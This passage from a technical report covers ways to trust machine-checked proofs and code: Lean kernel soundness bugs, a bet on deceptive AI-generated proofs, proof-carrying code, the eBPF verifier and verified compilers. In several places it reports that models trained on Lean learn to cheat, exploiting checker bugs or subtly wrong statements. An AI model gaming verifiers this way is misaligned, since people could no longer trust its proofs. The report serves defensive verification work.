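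The Collatz bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, whose company uses a competing checker, published a "disproof" of the conjecture that AI had helped to write and that contained no `sorry`. Skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of what followed. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later. The kernel had omitted a check when handling certain data types. Lean's logic was sound, and its ordinary front end would have caught the error, but the submission sent its definition directly to the kernel. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that the bug could also defeat comparator.

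Nanoda made the check that Lean lacked but was missing a different one, and the proof exploited both flaws. Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week before the Lean report, so only an outdated version of nanoda accepted the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

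More fixes followed in August. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) lists two more kernel bugs and a memory error. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one of these kernel bugs using the company's internal models. The table shows which independent checks would have stopped each flaw.

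| Fixed in | Flaw | Checks that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | missing check on one kind of definition | comparator |
| 4.32.2 | missing check on some data types (Collatz) | current nanoda, but not comparator alone or lean4lean |
| 4.33.0 | three more soundness bugs | comparator for two, an external checker such as nanoda for the third |
| 4.33.1 | mistaken test of whether an expression is a proposition | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
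| 4.33.1 | equality tests whose results depended on earlier tests | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | memory error in Lean's runtime | nanoda |

Lean4lean, a third kernel, is written in Lean itself. The mistaken test is the most worrying entry in the table, because the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the same bogus proof. According to Hindustan Times, a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That holds for most of the entries, but programmers who implement the same rules can make the same mistake. Even if the bugs differ, an author who wants to deceive two kernels can look for a flaw in each and combine them, as in the Collatz file.

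The memory error shows that users trust more code than the kernel's own lines. The official kernel depends on Lean's runtime and, for large numbers, on the arithmetic library GMP, whose older versions contain bugs that can lead to false results in rare cases. Lean 4.33.1 requires a newer version of GMP. A kernel that uses neither the runtime nor GMP avoids both problems, which is a good reason to write kernels in different languages. Since April 2026 the FRO has run a public "arena", where anyone can submit a kernel to be compared with others.

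Some of the bugs had probably been there for years, and AI models made them easier to find, so their number doesn't show that Lean became less reliable in 2026. Each repair makes false proofs harder to build. But hostile authors can use the same models, and a record of reported bugs omits any that someone has found and kept secret.

### Checkers that come with their own proof

Another defence is to prove the checker correct. Kumar and the other developers of Candle, a version of HOL Light, proved down to the machine code that it accepts only theorems that follow from HOL Light's logic. But Candle can't check Lean proofs, because Lean uses a different and more complicated logic.

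*Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a Lean kernel of the same name and proves parts of it correct. It was the first complete alternative to the official kernel, and it can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, though it takes 20 to 50% longer than the official one. The verification attempt soon exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But the Collatz bug also affected lean4lean, whose code for data types is ported from the official kernel and wasn't covered by the verification.

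Two newer Lean checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A proof that a checker is sound has to start from assumptions of its own. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. A proof within Lean's logic that a complete Lean checker never accepts a contradiction would also prove that logic consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The proof must therefore assume something stronger, or show only that the checker follows the written rules. Another checker also has to confirm the proof. A hidden flaw would then have to get past that checker too, which is a much smaller risk than trusting thousands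 of unverified lines of code.

### A wager on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a serious deception will succeed within a year. The one who bets on "yes" wins if somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

- It passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it in the community's forum, for example because it claims an important result.
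- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either through a bug in Lean or because the statement subtly differs from what it should be.

The Collatz "disproof" wouldn't have counted, because human reviewers and Claude could see that it was a cheat. The person betting on "yes" expects future cheats to be better disguised. AI companies train models on Lean because it scores proofs automatically, and models trained this way repeatedly learn to cheat. It is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers were looking for all the bugs they reported or whether a model found some while trying to raise its score.

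The opponent, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, and disagrees only about detection. An exploit has to pass through the exported data, which experts can safely inspect with as many tools as they like, and a malformed definition tends to behave oddly in at least one of them. For instance, when someone writes the Collatz file's bad definition as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The opponent admits having thought less about subtly wrong statements, and worries about small exploits hidden in very large proofs.

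### Seventeen million lines

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through the answers, and other reports add detail.

- **Is the statement the right one?** The proof uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib and that Alpöge hadn't written.
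- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT rebuilt it in isolation and got files identical to the last byte.
- **Does it prove exactly that statement?** According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed this, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
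- **Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?** Every kernel accepted it. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the times as about 28 minutes for nanoda and just over three minutes for con-leche. Lean4lean at first hit a limit on the number of steps in 5 of the 175,187 files, and accepted those too once Sutherland had raised the limit.

Some of this was unfinished when the communities announced their full confidence on 21 November. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a day later the official kernel was still rechecking the full export, although it had already checked every file separately. Sutherland put the probability that something is wrong at "approximately zero". Human refereeing has provided less certainty. A panel of twelve referees spent four years on a proof of Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres and declared itself 99% certain that the proof was correct.

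The wager is consistent with the verdict on the Riemann proof. Someone could be nearly certain of a proof that several unrelated kernels accept, two of them verified, and still expect some other, false proof to pass comparator and fool a few experts for two days. Comparator is the only checker that the false proof has to pass for the bet, and the 2026 bugs show that comparator is easier to defeat when it relies on the official kernel alone.

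Mistakes are easier to catch in both of these cases than in everyday software. Thousands of mathematicians cared whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and its statement fits on one line. The specification of the Djinnlang translator runs to thousands of lines, any of which could contain a mistake. A refutation of the Collatz conjecture also makes experts suspicious at once, while nobody would spend an evening checking the proof of a payroll program. The opponent's argument in the wager depends on people examining the proof, so it gives little reassurance when a computer runs every accepted program immediately.

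AI-written code therefore has to rely almost entirely on automatic checks. Checking time is not much of an obstacle for a program that people intend to use. Each version needs its proof rechecked only once, together with everything the proof imports, and con-leche took three minutes for 17 million lines. A customer can therefore run several kernels, including a verified one, and reject the program if any of them rejects its proof. In the 2025 discussion, the developer of nanoda doubted that such rechecking would be practical inside a training loop.

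Customers should also keep the exported proofs. When somebody discovers a soundness bug, customers can run the repaired kernel on every proof they have accepted. A proof that exploited the bug will fail, and they can withdraw the program it certified, though by then the program may have been running for months.

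## What does proof-carrying code add?

Proof-carrying code is machine code that travels with a proof that it is safe to run. Most of the proofs described so far concern programs in languages such as Lean, Dafny or Rust, which a compiler must still translate before a processor can execute them. Someone who receives only the translated file can't use such a proof to check it. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how an operating system's kernel (its most privileged part, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) could accept machine code from strangers:

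1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It consists of a procedure that turns any machine program into a logical condition, a set of proof rules, and a precondition that the receiver promises to make true whenever it calls the program.
2. The producer writes or compiles the machine code, runs the procedure on it, and proves the resulting condition.
3. The producer sends the code and the proof in one file.
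4. The receiver runs the procedure on the delivered code and so computes the condition again.
5. A small checker confirms that every step of the proof follows the rules and that the proof ends in exactly this condition.
6. The receiver then runs the code at full speed, without any further checks.

The receiver has to compute the condition itself. If it relied on the producer's version, an attacker could send a harmful program with a valid proof about a harmless one. The checker in Necula and Lee's prototype took about five pages of C.

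### One memory read

Necula and Lee give the example of a kernel that keeps a table with two words for each process, a tag and a data word. Each word takes up 8 bytes. When the kernel calls a process's code, register r0 holds the address of that process's entry. The code may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag isn't 0. With rd(*a*) for "the program may read address *a*" and wr(*a*) for "the program may write there", the precondition is

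r0 mod 2<sup>64</sup> = r0 ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)).

The signs ⊕ and ⊖ stand for the processor's addition and subtraction, which wrap around at 2<sup>64</sup>. The first clause just means that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value. These instructions from the example read the tag in a roundabout way, as compiled code often does:

```
ADDQ r0, 8, r1      r1 := r0 ⊕ 8
LDQ  r2, −8(r1)     r2 := the word at address r1 ⊖ 8
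RET                 return
```

The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. At RET nothing remains to be shown, so the condition there is "true". The policy's rule for a read demands that the program may read the address, and that the condition for the rest of the program holds once the register has its new value. Before LDQ, the condition is therefore rd(r1 ⊖ 8). The rule for an addition replaces the register by the sum, just as Hoare's axiom for assignments does, which gives

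rd((r0 ⊕ 8) ⊖ 8).

The producer has to prove that the precondition implies this for every value of r0 and every content of memory. The proof is short:

- The precondition contains r0 mod 2<sup>64</sup> = r0.
- One of the policy's proof rules states that (*a* ⊕ *b*) ⊖ *b* = *a* whenever *a* mod 2<sup>64</sup> = *a*. So (r0 ⊕ 8) ⊖ 8 = r0.
- The precondition also contains rd(r0), and replacing r0 by its equal gives the condition.

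If an attacker changes −8 to 8 in the delivered file, the program would read the tag of the next process. The receiver computes rd((r0 ⊕ 8) ⊕ 8), which doesn't match the enclosed proof. No other proof exists, because the precondition doesn't allow access to that address. If the attacker changes −8 to 0 instead, the program would read its own data word, which the policy permits, so the receiver would accept it with a new proof. Tampering can therefore succeed only if the altered program still obeys the policy.

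The full example also adds 1 to the data word, but skips the write if the tag is 0. The condition for the write only has to hold when the tag isn't 0, and the precondition implies it in that case. Checking the proof for the whole program took 1.4 milliseconds.

### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small program that decides whether an application should receive a packet arriving from the network. It has to be fast because it runs on every packet, and a mistake could damage the whole system because the filter runs inside the kernel. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, to write only to the scratch memory, and to jump only forwards. It also prohibited the filter from changing certain registers.

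The last rule also guarantees that the filter halts within a bounded number of steps. Without backward jumps, no instruction can run twice, so a filter with 47 instructions takes at most 47 steps.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
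| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. After Necula and Lee added some facts about arithmetic to a simple automatic prover, it found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds.

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded on a university network and compared them with three other ways of keeping a filter safe:

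- **The BSD Packet Filter (BPF)** interprets the filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. It was about ten times slower.
- **Software fault isolation** inserts checks into the machine code before each memory access. The filters with proofs ran about 25% faster.
- **Modula-3**, a safe programming language, relies on its compiler to insert checks. Its filters were slower too.

The 25% is the best measure of the checks' own effect on running time, because both versions started from the same assembly code. The other two comparisons also reflect Necula and Lee's hand-tuning. Checking a proof takes time once, at the start. For the TCP filter, faster filtering made up for that time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

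Programs with loops were harder to certify. Necula and Lee certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that ran twice as fast as the operating system's C version, but they had to write its loop invariant by hand. They called this the main obstacle to producing such proofs automatically. Language models have since become good at finding invariants, at least for short programs.

### What the receiver no longer has to trust

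A proof about source code carries over to the compiled program only if the compiler translates it correctly. With proof-carrying code, a compiler error that makes the program unsafe also makes the safety condition unprovable, so the receiver doesn't need to trust the compiler, or even know which one the producer used. This holds only for the properties in the policy. The checker won't detect a compiler error that makes the program return a wrong number without breaking a safety rule.

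Proof-carrying code lets each receiver check a program against its proof, without consulting anyone or knowing who wrote it. Many systems instead accept software because a known company has signed it, but a signature shows only where the code came from, and a company can sign an unsafe program. Proof-carrying code suits programs from an AI system that nobody trusts, and Tegmark and Omohundro made it part of their 2023 proposal for controlling AI.

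The receiver still has to trust the procedure that computes the condition to be proved, the proof rules, the checker, and the description of the processor. Necula and Lee's processor description leaves out caches, timing and interrupts, so their proofs don't cover leaks through timing.

A small mistake in the rules can let an attacker prove any program safe. Suppose the policy included the rule (*a* ⊕ *b*) ⊖ *b* = *a* but left out the requirement that *a* mod 2<sup>64</sup> = *a*. For *a* = 2<sup>64</sup> and *b* = 0, the left side is 0, so the rule would yield 0 = 2<sup>64</sup>, a contradiction from which anything can be proved.

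Andrew Appel of Princeton University proposed foundational proof-carrying code in 2001 to remove most of these rules from the trusted base. The receiver publishes only a general logic, a definition of what each machine instruction does, and a definition of safety. A program is safe if no run of it reaches a step that the policy forbids. The producer must prove safety from these definitions. The producer may still compute conditions backwards, as above, but must first prove that the method is sound. For the memory read, this includes proving that the rule for LDQ agrees with the definition of what LDQ does. Necula and Lee had done this part of the reasoning on paper, in a separate technical report, whereas in Appel's scheme the checker checks it.

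A foundational system needs far less trusted code. In a later commercial system for Java programs, the procedure that computed the conditions to be proved had about 23,000 lines of C. In 2002 Appel and colleagues presented a foundational system whose whole trusted part, including the checker, had fewer than 2,700 lines. But somebody has to prove every rule sound, and that took years of research for common language features such as data structures that a program can overwrite.

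### Policies that limit time and memory

In 1998 Necula and Lee extended their method to software agents, which are programs sent to run on other people's computers, for example to look up prices. The computer's owner wants to know that an agent won't run forever, so the policy can also limit resources such as the number of instructions the agent executes.

One way to express such a limit is a counter that exists only in the proof. Let *t* be the number of instructions the program may still execute. The rule for every instruction then also demands *t* ≥ 1, and replaces *t* by *t* − 1 in the condition for the rest of the program. For the three instructions above, this adds

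*t* ≥ 1 ∧ *t* − 1 ≥ 1 ∧ *t* − 2 ≥ 1,

which the producer can prove if the precondition grants a budget of at least 3. For a loop, the invariant has to relate the budget to the work that remains. If a pass takes 8 instructions, *k* passes remain and 5 instructions follow the loop, the invariant is *t* ≥ 8*k* + 5. It stays true because each pass lowers both sides by 8.

The European research project Mobile Resource Guarantees, which began in 2002, took a similar approach to memory use. Its compiler translated a functional language into Java bytecode, used Hofmann and Jost's types to work out a limit on memory use, and attached a certificate that the receiver could check. Insertion sort, for example, needs no new memory for the list because it can reuse the cells it takes apart. CrossCheck's certificates for C programs divide the work between producer and receiver in the same way.

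### The verifier in the Linux kernel

eBPF, a widely used feature of Linux, is related to this scheme and grew out of the packet filter that Necula and Lee measured. Companies use it to add their own code to the kernel for networking, monitoring and security. Before the kernel loads such a program, its verifier tries to show that the program uses memory safely and halts. The program comes without a proof, so the verifier looks for one by following the paths through the program and recording which values each register could hold. If it can't rule out a forbidden action on some path, it rejects the program.

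The search has to end quickly, so the verifier sets limits. Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives these:

- A program from a user without special privileges may have at most 4,096 instructions.
- For any program, the verifier examines at most 1 million instructions.
- A program may use at most 512 bytes of stack, the memory for its local variables. That is enough for 64 eight-byte integers.

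The second limit counts an instruction again each time the verifier reaches it on another path. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (qmonnet, 2023) points out that a program could therefore have a million instructions only if it had no branches.

Loops use up this allowance quickly because the verifier follows them one pass at a time, and nested loops can exhaust the million instructions even if each makes few passes (Zingerman, 2026, *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*). Zingerman tested an analysis that handles all passes at once. For a loop that counts *i* from 0 to 999, it assumes only that *i* is in that range, and the verifier finishes after two visits instead of a thousand. Of 382 complex programs, 89 needed less than half as many instructions examined, but 38 programs that the verifier used to accept now failed verification.

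Programmers can get around the problem by calling `bpf_loop`, a kernel function that repeats a piece of code. The kernel allows about 8 million passes per call, and one call can contain another, so a program the verifier accepts may still run for hours.

The verifier is also far from a small trusted checker. Sun and Su note in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that all of its complicated code must be trusted, and that frequent updates keep introducing bugs that let unsafe programs through.

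### Letting the user supply the missing proof

The verifier also rejects many safe programs, because it describes the possible values only roughly. At SOSP 2025, a leading conference on operating systems, Hao Sun and colleagues presented a remedy called BCF. The kernel asks for a proof only where its own analysis gets stuck. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed adding it to Linux and gave this example, in which *x* is a random 32-bit number:

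```
w := x shifted right by 31 places, keeping the sign
w := w AND −134
if w ≤ −1 and w = −136: read a register that nothing has written
```

The shift fills all 32 bits with copies of the sign bit, so *w* is 0 or −1. The bitwise AND turns this into 0 or −134. Since *w* can never be −136, the forbidden read never happens. But the verifier records only which bits of *w* might be 1, as if each could vary independently. −136 fits that pattern, so the verifier follows the impossible path and rejects the program.

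With BCF, the kernel goes back over the path and writes down exact formulas for the values and the tests. It then sends them to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which has to prove that no *x* satisfies

((*x* >> 31) AND −134) ≤ −1 ∧ ((*x* >> 31) AND −134) = −136.

The solver cvc5 returns a proof of 715 steps. A checker in the kernel checks each step once and confirms that the last is the required statement. The verifier then drops the path and continues. This lets the kernel use a solver with over 500,000 lines of code while trusting only a checker with about 5,000.

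In Sun's tests, BCF made it possible to load 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked it in about three seconds. In a reply to the maintainer of Linux's BPF code, Sun explained that the 512 programs came from a collection of 1,588 compiled files, after removing those that led the verifier through the same analysis. The result therefore measures how often BCF makes a rejected program loadable, not how many programs the verifier rejects in everyday use.

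*Keel* (2026) reports that for some kinds of proof step, BCF's checker read the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. *Keel* replaces it with a checker that takes the same certificates and is proved correct in Lean.

Other researchers want to move more of the search out of the kernel. In Wu, Feng and colleagues' *VEP*, programmers annotate their code, a verifier outside the kernel works from the annotations, and a small checker examines the resulting bytecode. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype whose certificate contains the loop invariants. For a loop that reads through a packet, the kernel only has to check the supplied invariant and confirm that it keeps every read inside the packet. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far. Fink expects the safety policy to be one of the main difficulties, since it must cover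 every kernel function that a program may call and change whenever those functions do.

AI agents already write eBPF programs, and the verifier rejects some of them. For Linux 7.3, developers rewrote many of the verifier's error messages to state which rule failed, where in the source code it failed, and what change might help. One reason, according to Dwivedi (2026) in *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h*, is that unclear messages slow down agents, which could otherwise revise their code very quickly.

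### Proofs attached to AI outputs

*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) was an early attempt to apply proof-carrying code to language models. The user of a coding assistant picks a safety property, such as "no file path contains two dots in a row", from a list instead of writing a formal specification. The property becomes a precondition of every function that accesses the file system. The model writes its code in Dafny, whose verifier must then prove that the precondition holds at each call.

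Kamran and colleagues tested this on a single task with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The function had to append a file name to the path of a user's documents folder. If an attacker supplies "../../etc/passwd" as the file name, the resulting path leads out of the folder to a system file. GPT-4's ordinary Python code allowed this. Its Dafny version passed the verifier on the first attempt and cost 11 cents. It passed because it made a harmless file name a precondition, so the caller still has to check the name.

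Later work covers what AI agents do as well as the code they write. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires a proof with each call an agent makes to an outside tool. Suppose an agent has spent €70 under a contract that limits its spending to €100. To buy something for €20, it must prove that every possible outcome of the purchase keeps its spending within the limit. The list of possible outcomes comes from a model of the tool, so the guarantee depends on that model being right.

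*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses a type checker instead of separate proofs. Agents write their actions as programs in Scala 3, and the type checker rejects any program that uses a file or connection without permission, or that could leak data from a part meant to have no side effects. On two benchmarks, agents performed about as well under these restrictions as without them.

For AI outputs that are answers instead of programs, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that the AI system deliver a proof with each answer. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a formal rule φ. The proof has to establish that φ(*x*, *y*) = 1 for signed input documents *x* and an answer *y*, such as the tax due. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer, proof and checker version in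 a ledger that nobody can alter. An auditor can later confirm that the proof existed at that time, but its contents stay secret until the audit.

Avni and colleagues worked out examples for tax, self-driving cars and recommendations. The method doesn't apply to free-form text, and it can't verify that the input documents are genuine or that φ expresses the law correctly.

### A safe program may still be useless

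Because a safety policy is the same for every program of a kind, a receiver can write it once and reuse it, but the policy can't specify what a particular program should do. For example, a packet filter that rejects every packet needs only two instructions, one to set the result to 0 and one to return. It satisfies Necula and Lee's policy, but no application would receive any packets. Kamran and colleagues had the same problem and had to read GPT-4's function themselves to see whether it did its job.

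Foley and Hoare's requirements for Quicksort include that the sorted section of the array be in order, that it be a permutation of its original contents, and that everything outside it stay unchanged. For a program that sorts a section of an array, a memory-safety policy would enforce the last of these requirements but not the first two.

Safe programs can also do harm that the policy's author didn't think of. Ten open-source eBPF programs that the Linux verifier accepts leaked remnants of earlier events, including file paths that identify users, to ordinary software, even though all their memory accesses were within the rules.

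Necula and Lee's method is not limited to generic properties. A policy may include a postcondition, which was simply "true" in their experiments. A receiver could use the full sorting specification as the postcondition, and the checker would work as before. But the receiver would then need a separate specification for each task, and any of these could be incomplete. The producer would also have to prove that the machine code meets the specification, and in machine code a list is just a series of numbers at certain addresses.

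## Does the compiled program still do what was proved?

The compiled program does what was proved only if the compiler translates it correctly. Most proofs are about the source program or a mathematical model of it, so a compiler bug can produce code that lacks the proved properties. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) presents a verified compiler as the remedy. The compiler's developer proves once, for all programs, that the generated code behaves as the source program's semantics prescribe, and a proof assistant checks the proof. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, translates C into assembly language, the readable form of machine code.

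### The compiler's own theorem

CompCert's theorem is about behaviours. A behaviour is what an outside observer could notice about a run: its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it halts, runs forever or "goes wrong". A C program goes wrong when it does something for which C prescribes no result, such as reading beyond the end of an array. Let Beh(*p*) be the set of behaviours that program *p* can have. For every C program *p* and assembly program *a*,

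compile(*p*) = OK(*a*) ∧ *p* cannot go wrong ⇒ Beh(*a*) ⊆ Beh(*p*).

If the compiler produces *a* from a program *p* that can't go wrong, *a* does only what *p* could have done. *a* may have fewer possible behaviours than *p*, because C leaves some choices open, such as which side of an addition to evaluate first, and the compiler may settle them. So if every behaviour of *p* meets the specification, every behaviour of *a* does too. A proof that *p* is totally correct already has to show that *p* can't go wrong.

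### Proving one small pass correct

CompCert translates a program in about twenty passes, and each pass has its own proof. The proof is usually a simulation argument, which compares the execution of the pass's input program with that of its output program.

Take Hoare's division program, and suppose its author also copies *r* into a variable *t* that nothing ever uses. One pass deletes such useless assignments:

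```
     before the pass           after the pass
1    r := x                    r := x
2    q := 0                    q := 0
3    if y > r, go to 7         if y > r, go to 7
4    t := r
5    r := r − y                r := r − y
6    q := q + 1, go to 3       q := q + 1, go to 3
7    return q and r            return q and r
```

The proof first defines when the two programs are in matching states. Here *x*, *y*, *r* and *q* must have the same values in both, and both programs must be at the same line, except that line 4 on the left matches line 5 on the right. The value of *t* doesn't matter. The proof then shows that no step of the old program can break the match for good:

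- **Line 3:** both programs compare the same numbers, so both leave the loop or both stay in it. If they stay, the old program is at line 4 and the new one at line 5, which match.
- **Line 4:** the old program changes only *t* and moves to line 5. The new program waits, and the states still match.
- **All other lines:** both programs carry out the same instruction on the same values. None of these instructions reads *t*, which is why the deletion is safe.

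The programs start in matching states, so if the old one returns *q* and *r*, the new one returns the same numbers.

If the proof let the old program take steps forever while the new one waited, it would accept a compiler pass that turns an endless program into one that halts, for instance by deleting the loop "while true, do nothing". The proof therefore needs a measure that falls whenever the new program waits. Here the measure is 1 at line 4 and 0 everywhere else. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) describes this kind of simulation, with a measure, as the most general form used in CompCert.

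The argument shows that the new program can do whatever the old one does, but the theorem requires the converse, that the new program does only what the old one can do. If the new program is deterministic, meaning that it has only one possible run on each input, the converse follows because that run must be the one that matches the old program. If no pass adds a behaviour, neither does the whole sequence.

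### CompCert and CakeML

CompCert's proof covers the translation from a parsed C program to a data structure for the assembly program. According to Wang and colleagues, who ported CompCert to Lean, the theorem does not cover any step from preprocessing to parsing, or from printing the assembly text to linking. Users also have to trust the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions. The first verified version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

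Industry uses CompCert where a wrong instruction could be disastrous. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a platform for nuclear safety systems that generates C code and compiles it with CompCert. The platform's developers strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that lack a correctness proof.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of Standard ML, covers more of the path from source code to machine code. Its proof runs from the program's text to the bytes the processor reads, and includes the parser, the type checker and the garbage collector, which frees memory the program no longer needs. The compiler has also compiled itself inside a proof assistant, so the theorem applies to the compiler's own machine code. The machine-code guarantee for Candle, the verified proof checker, depends on CakeML. The proof still assumes that its models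 of the processor and of calls to the operating system are accurate. The theorem also allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, so a sorting program may stop before finishing but can't return an unsorted list.

### Random tests of C compilers

In 2011 researchers published the results of three years of testing eleven C compilers with Csmith, their generator of random C programs. They found bugs in all eleven and reported 325 in total, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

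The testers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which had no proof at the time. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right side is 0 or 1, so the result should always be 1. CompCert's code returned 0 because it compared the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler caught these by rejecting the code.

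The testers found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle passes after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle passes. This is strong evidence for the proof, since Csmith's developers had designed it mainly to find bugs in such passes. Leroy responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to the conversions between number types that had caused them.

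### Termination carries over, speed and memory use don't

Running forever counts as a behaviour, so if the source program always halts, the compiled program does too, provided it has enough memory. CompCert's model of the machine never runs out of stack, but a real machine can, and one did when running GPT 6 Astra's verified compressor.

The compiler's correctness theorem covers a program's behaviour, which doesn't include the number of steps. A compiler could insert a billion idle instructions after every line and still satisfy the theorem. Optimisation also changes the number of steps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Astra added a verified loop-unrolling pass to the Lean version of CompCert. The pass copies a loop's body so that the program jumps back less often, so a proved limit on the source loop's iterations no longer counts the compiled loop's iterations. Verified compilers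 also produce slower code than the best ordinary ones. On 29 test programs, code from GCC took about 20% less time than code from CompCert.

CerCo, a European research project that began in 2010, found a way to prove time limits for machine code by reasoning about the source program. Its compiler places labels in the source program, for example at the start, in each loop body and after each loop, and keeps them during compilation. It then adds up the clock cycles of the machine instructions that belong to each label and writes the totals into a copy of the source program. Suppose the division program's start takes 6 cycles, each pass of its loop 9 and its end 5. The source-level proof that the loop makes at most *x* passes then gives a limit of 9*x* + 11 cycles for the machine code. CerCo's compiler targeted a simple 8-bit microcontroller on which each instruction takes a fixed time, which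 is not the case on processors with caches.

Quentin Carbonneaux and colleagues did something similar for stack memory in 2014, with a modified CompCert. They recorded function calls and returns as events and proved that compilation never increases the stack space these events imply. A programmer can then prove a limit on the C program's stack use that leaves the memory per call as an unknown, and the compiler fills in the number. For example, the compiler would supply *F* in the earlier limit of (*n* + 1)·*F* bytes for the recursive insertion sort.

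Dall'Olio lists further work of this kind. Blazy, Maroneze and Pichardie verified an analysis of loop bounds, which later became part of a verified tool in CompCert for estimating worst-case execution time. A third CrossCheck paper certifies cycle limits, including the loop bounds, directly for compiled machine code.

Compilation can also remove protection against timing leaks. Barthe points out that a compiler can be correct by the usual definition without preserving security properties. For example, if a sorting program does the same work for every list, the compiler might replace part of it with a branch that depends on the data, which would bring the leak back. Either the compiler's proof has to cover security properties explicitly, or someone has to check them on the assembly code.

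### Checking each compilation afterwards

Translation validation means checking each of a compiler's results separately instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs. CompCert does this for register allocation, the choice of which variables to keep in the processor's registers. An unverified program makes the choice, and a verified checker examines every result.

Rinard uses the same method for all the optimisations in Axon, a compiler that Claude Code wrote in Lean together with its proofs. Every optimisation must produce a certificate that lists, for each instruction in the new program, the corresponding place in the old one and the equations that hold between the two programs' variables. The certificate records the matching relation from the simulation argument as data for one particular program. The checker has about 1,000 lines and its correctness proof more than 4,500, while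 the optimisations, about 1,350 lines, need no proof.

An early version of one optimisation moved constant assignments out of loops. It wrongly assumed that a variable assigned a constant somewhere in a loop has that value throughout. The certificate passed when this was true, but when a loop assigned two different constants to the same variable, the checker rejected the certificate and the compiler kept the original code. A mistake in an optimisation can therefore leave the compiled program slower, but never incorrect. The agent could write and deploy a better rule for register allocation within minutes because no proof had to change. The new rule made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast.

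The method suits an untrusted author because the checker rejects wrong results even from a hostile optimiser. The optimiser could still make the program slower or add a timing leak, since Axon's certificates cover only what the program computes.

Validation can also fail for a correct translation. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) reports that 4,800 random programs exposed 27 pairings of an optimisation with a failed check. An agent made 13 repairs to remove them, seven of them to the checker, mostly because it had been too strict. Axon can always fall back on its basic translation, which has a full proof and works for every well-formed program.

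*HELIX* (2026), a system for software that controls physical machines, combines both methods. It automatically proves the early translation steps correct for each program and uses a verified compiler for its last step, though its developers call this compiler correct only "with caveats". The output is in LLVM's intermediate language, and LLVM, which has not been proved correct, turns it into machine code.

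### From a proof assistant to the processor

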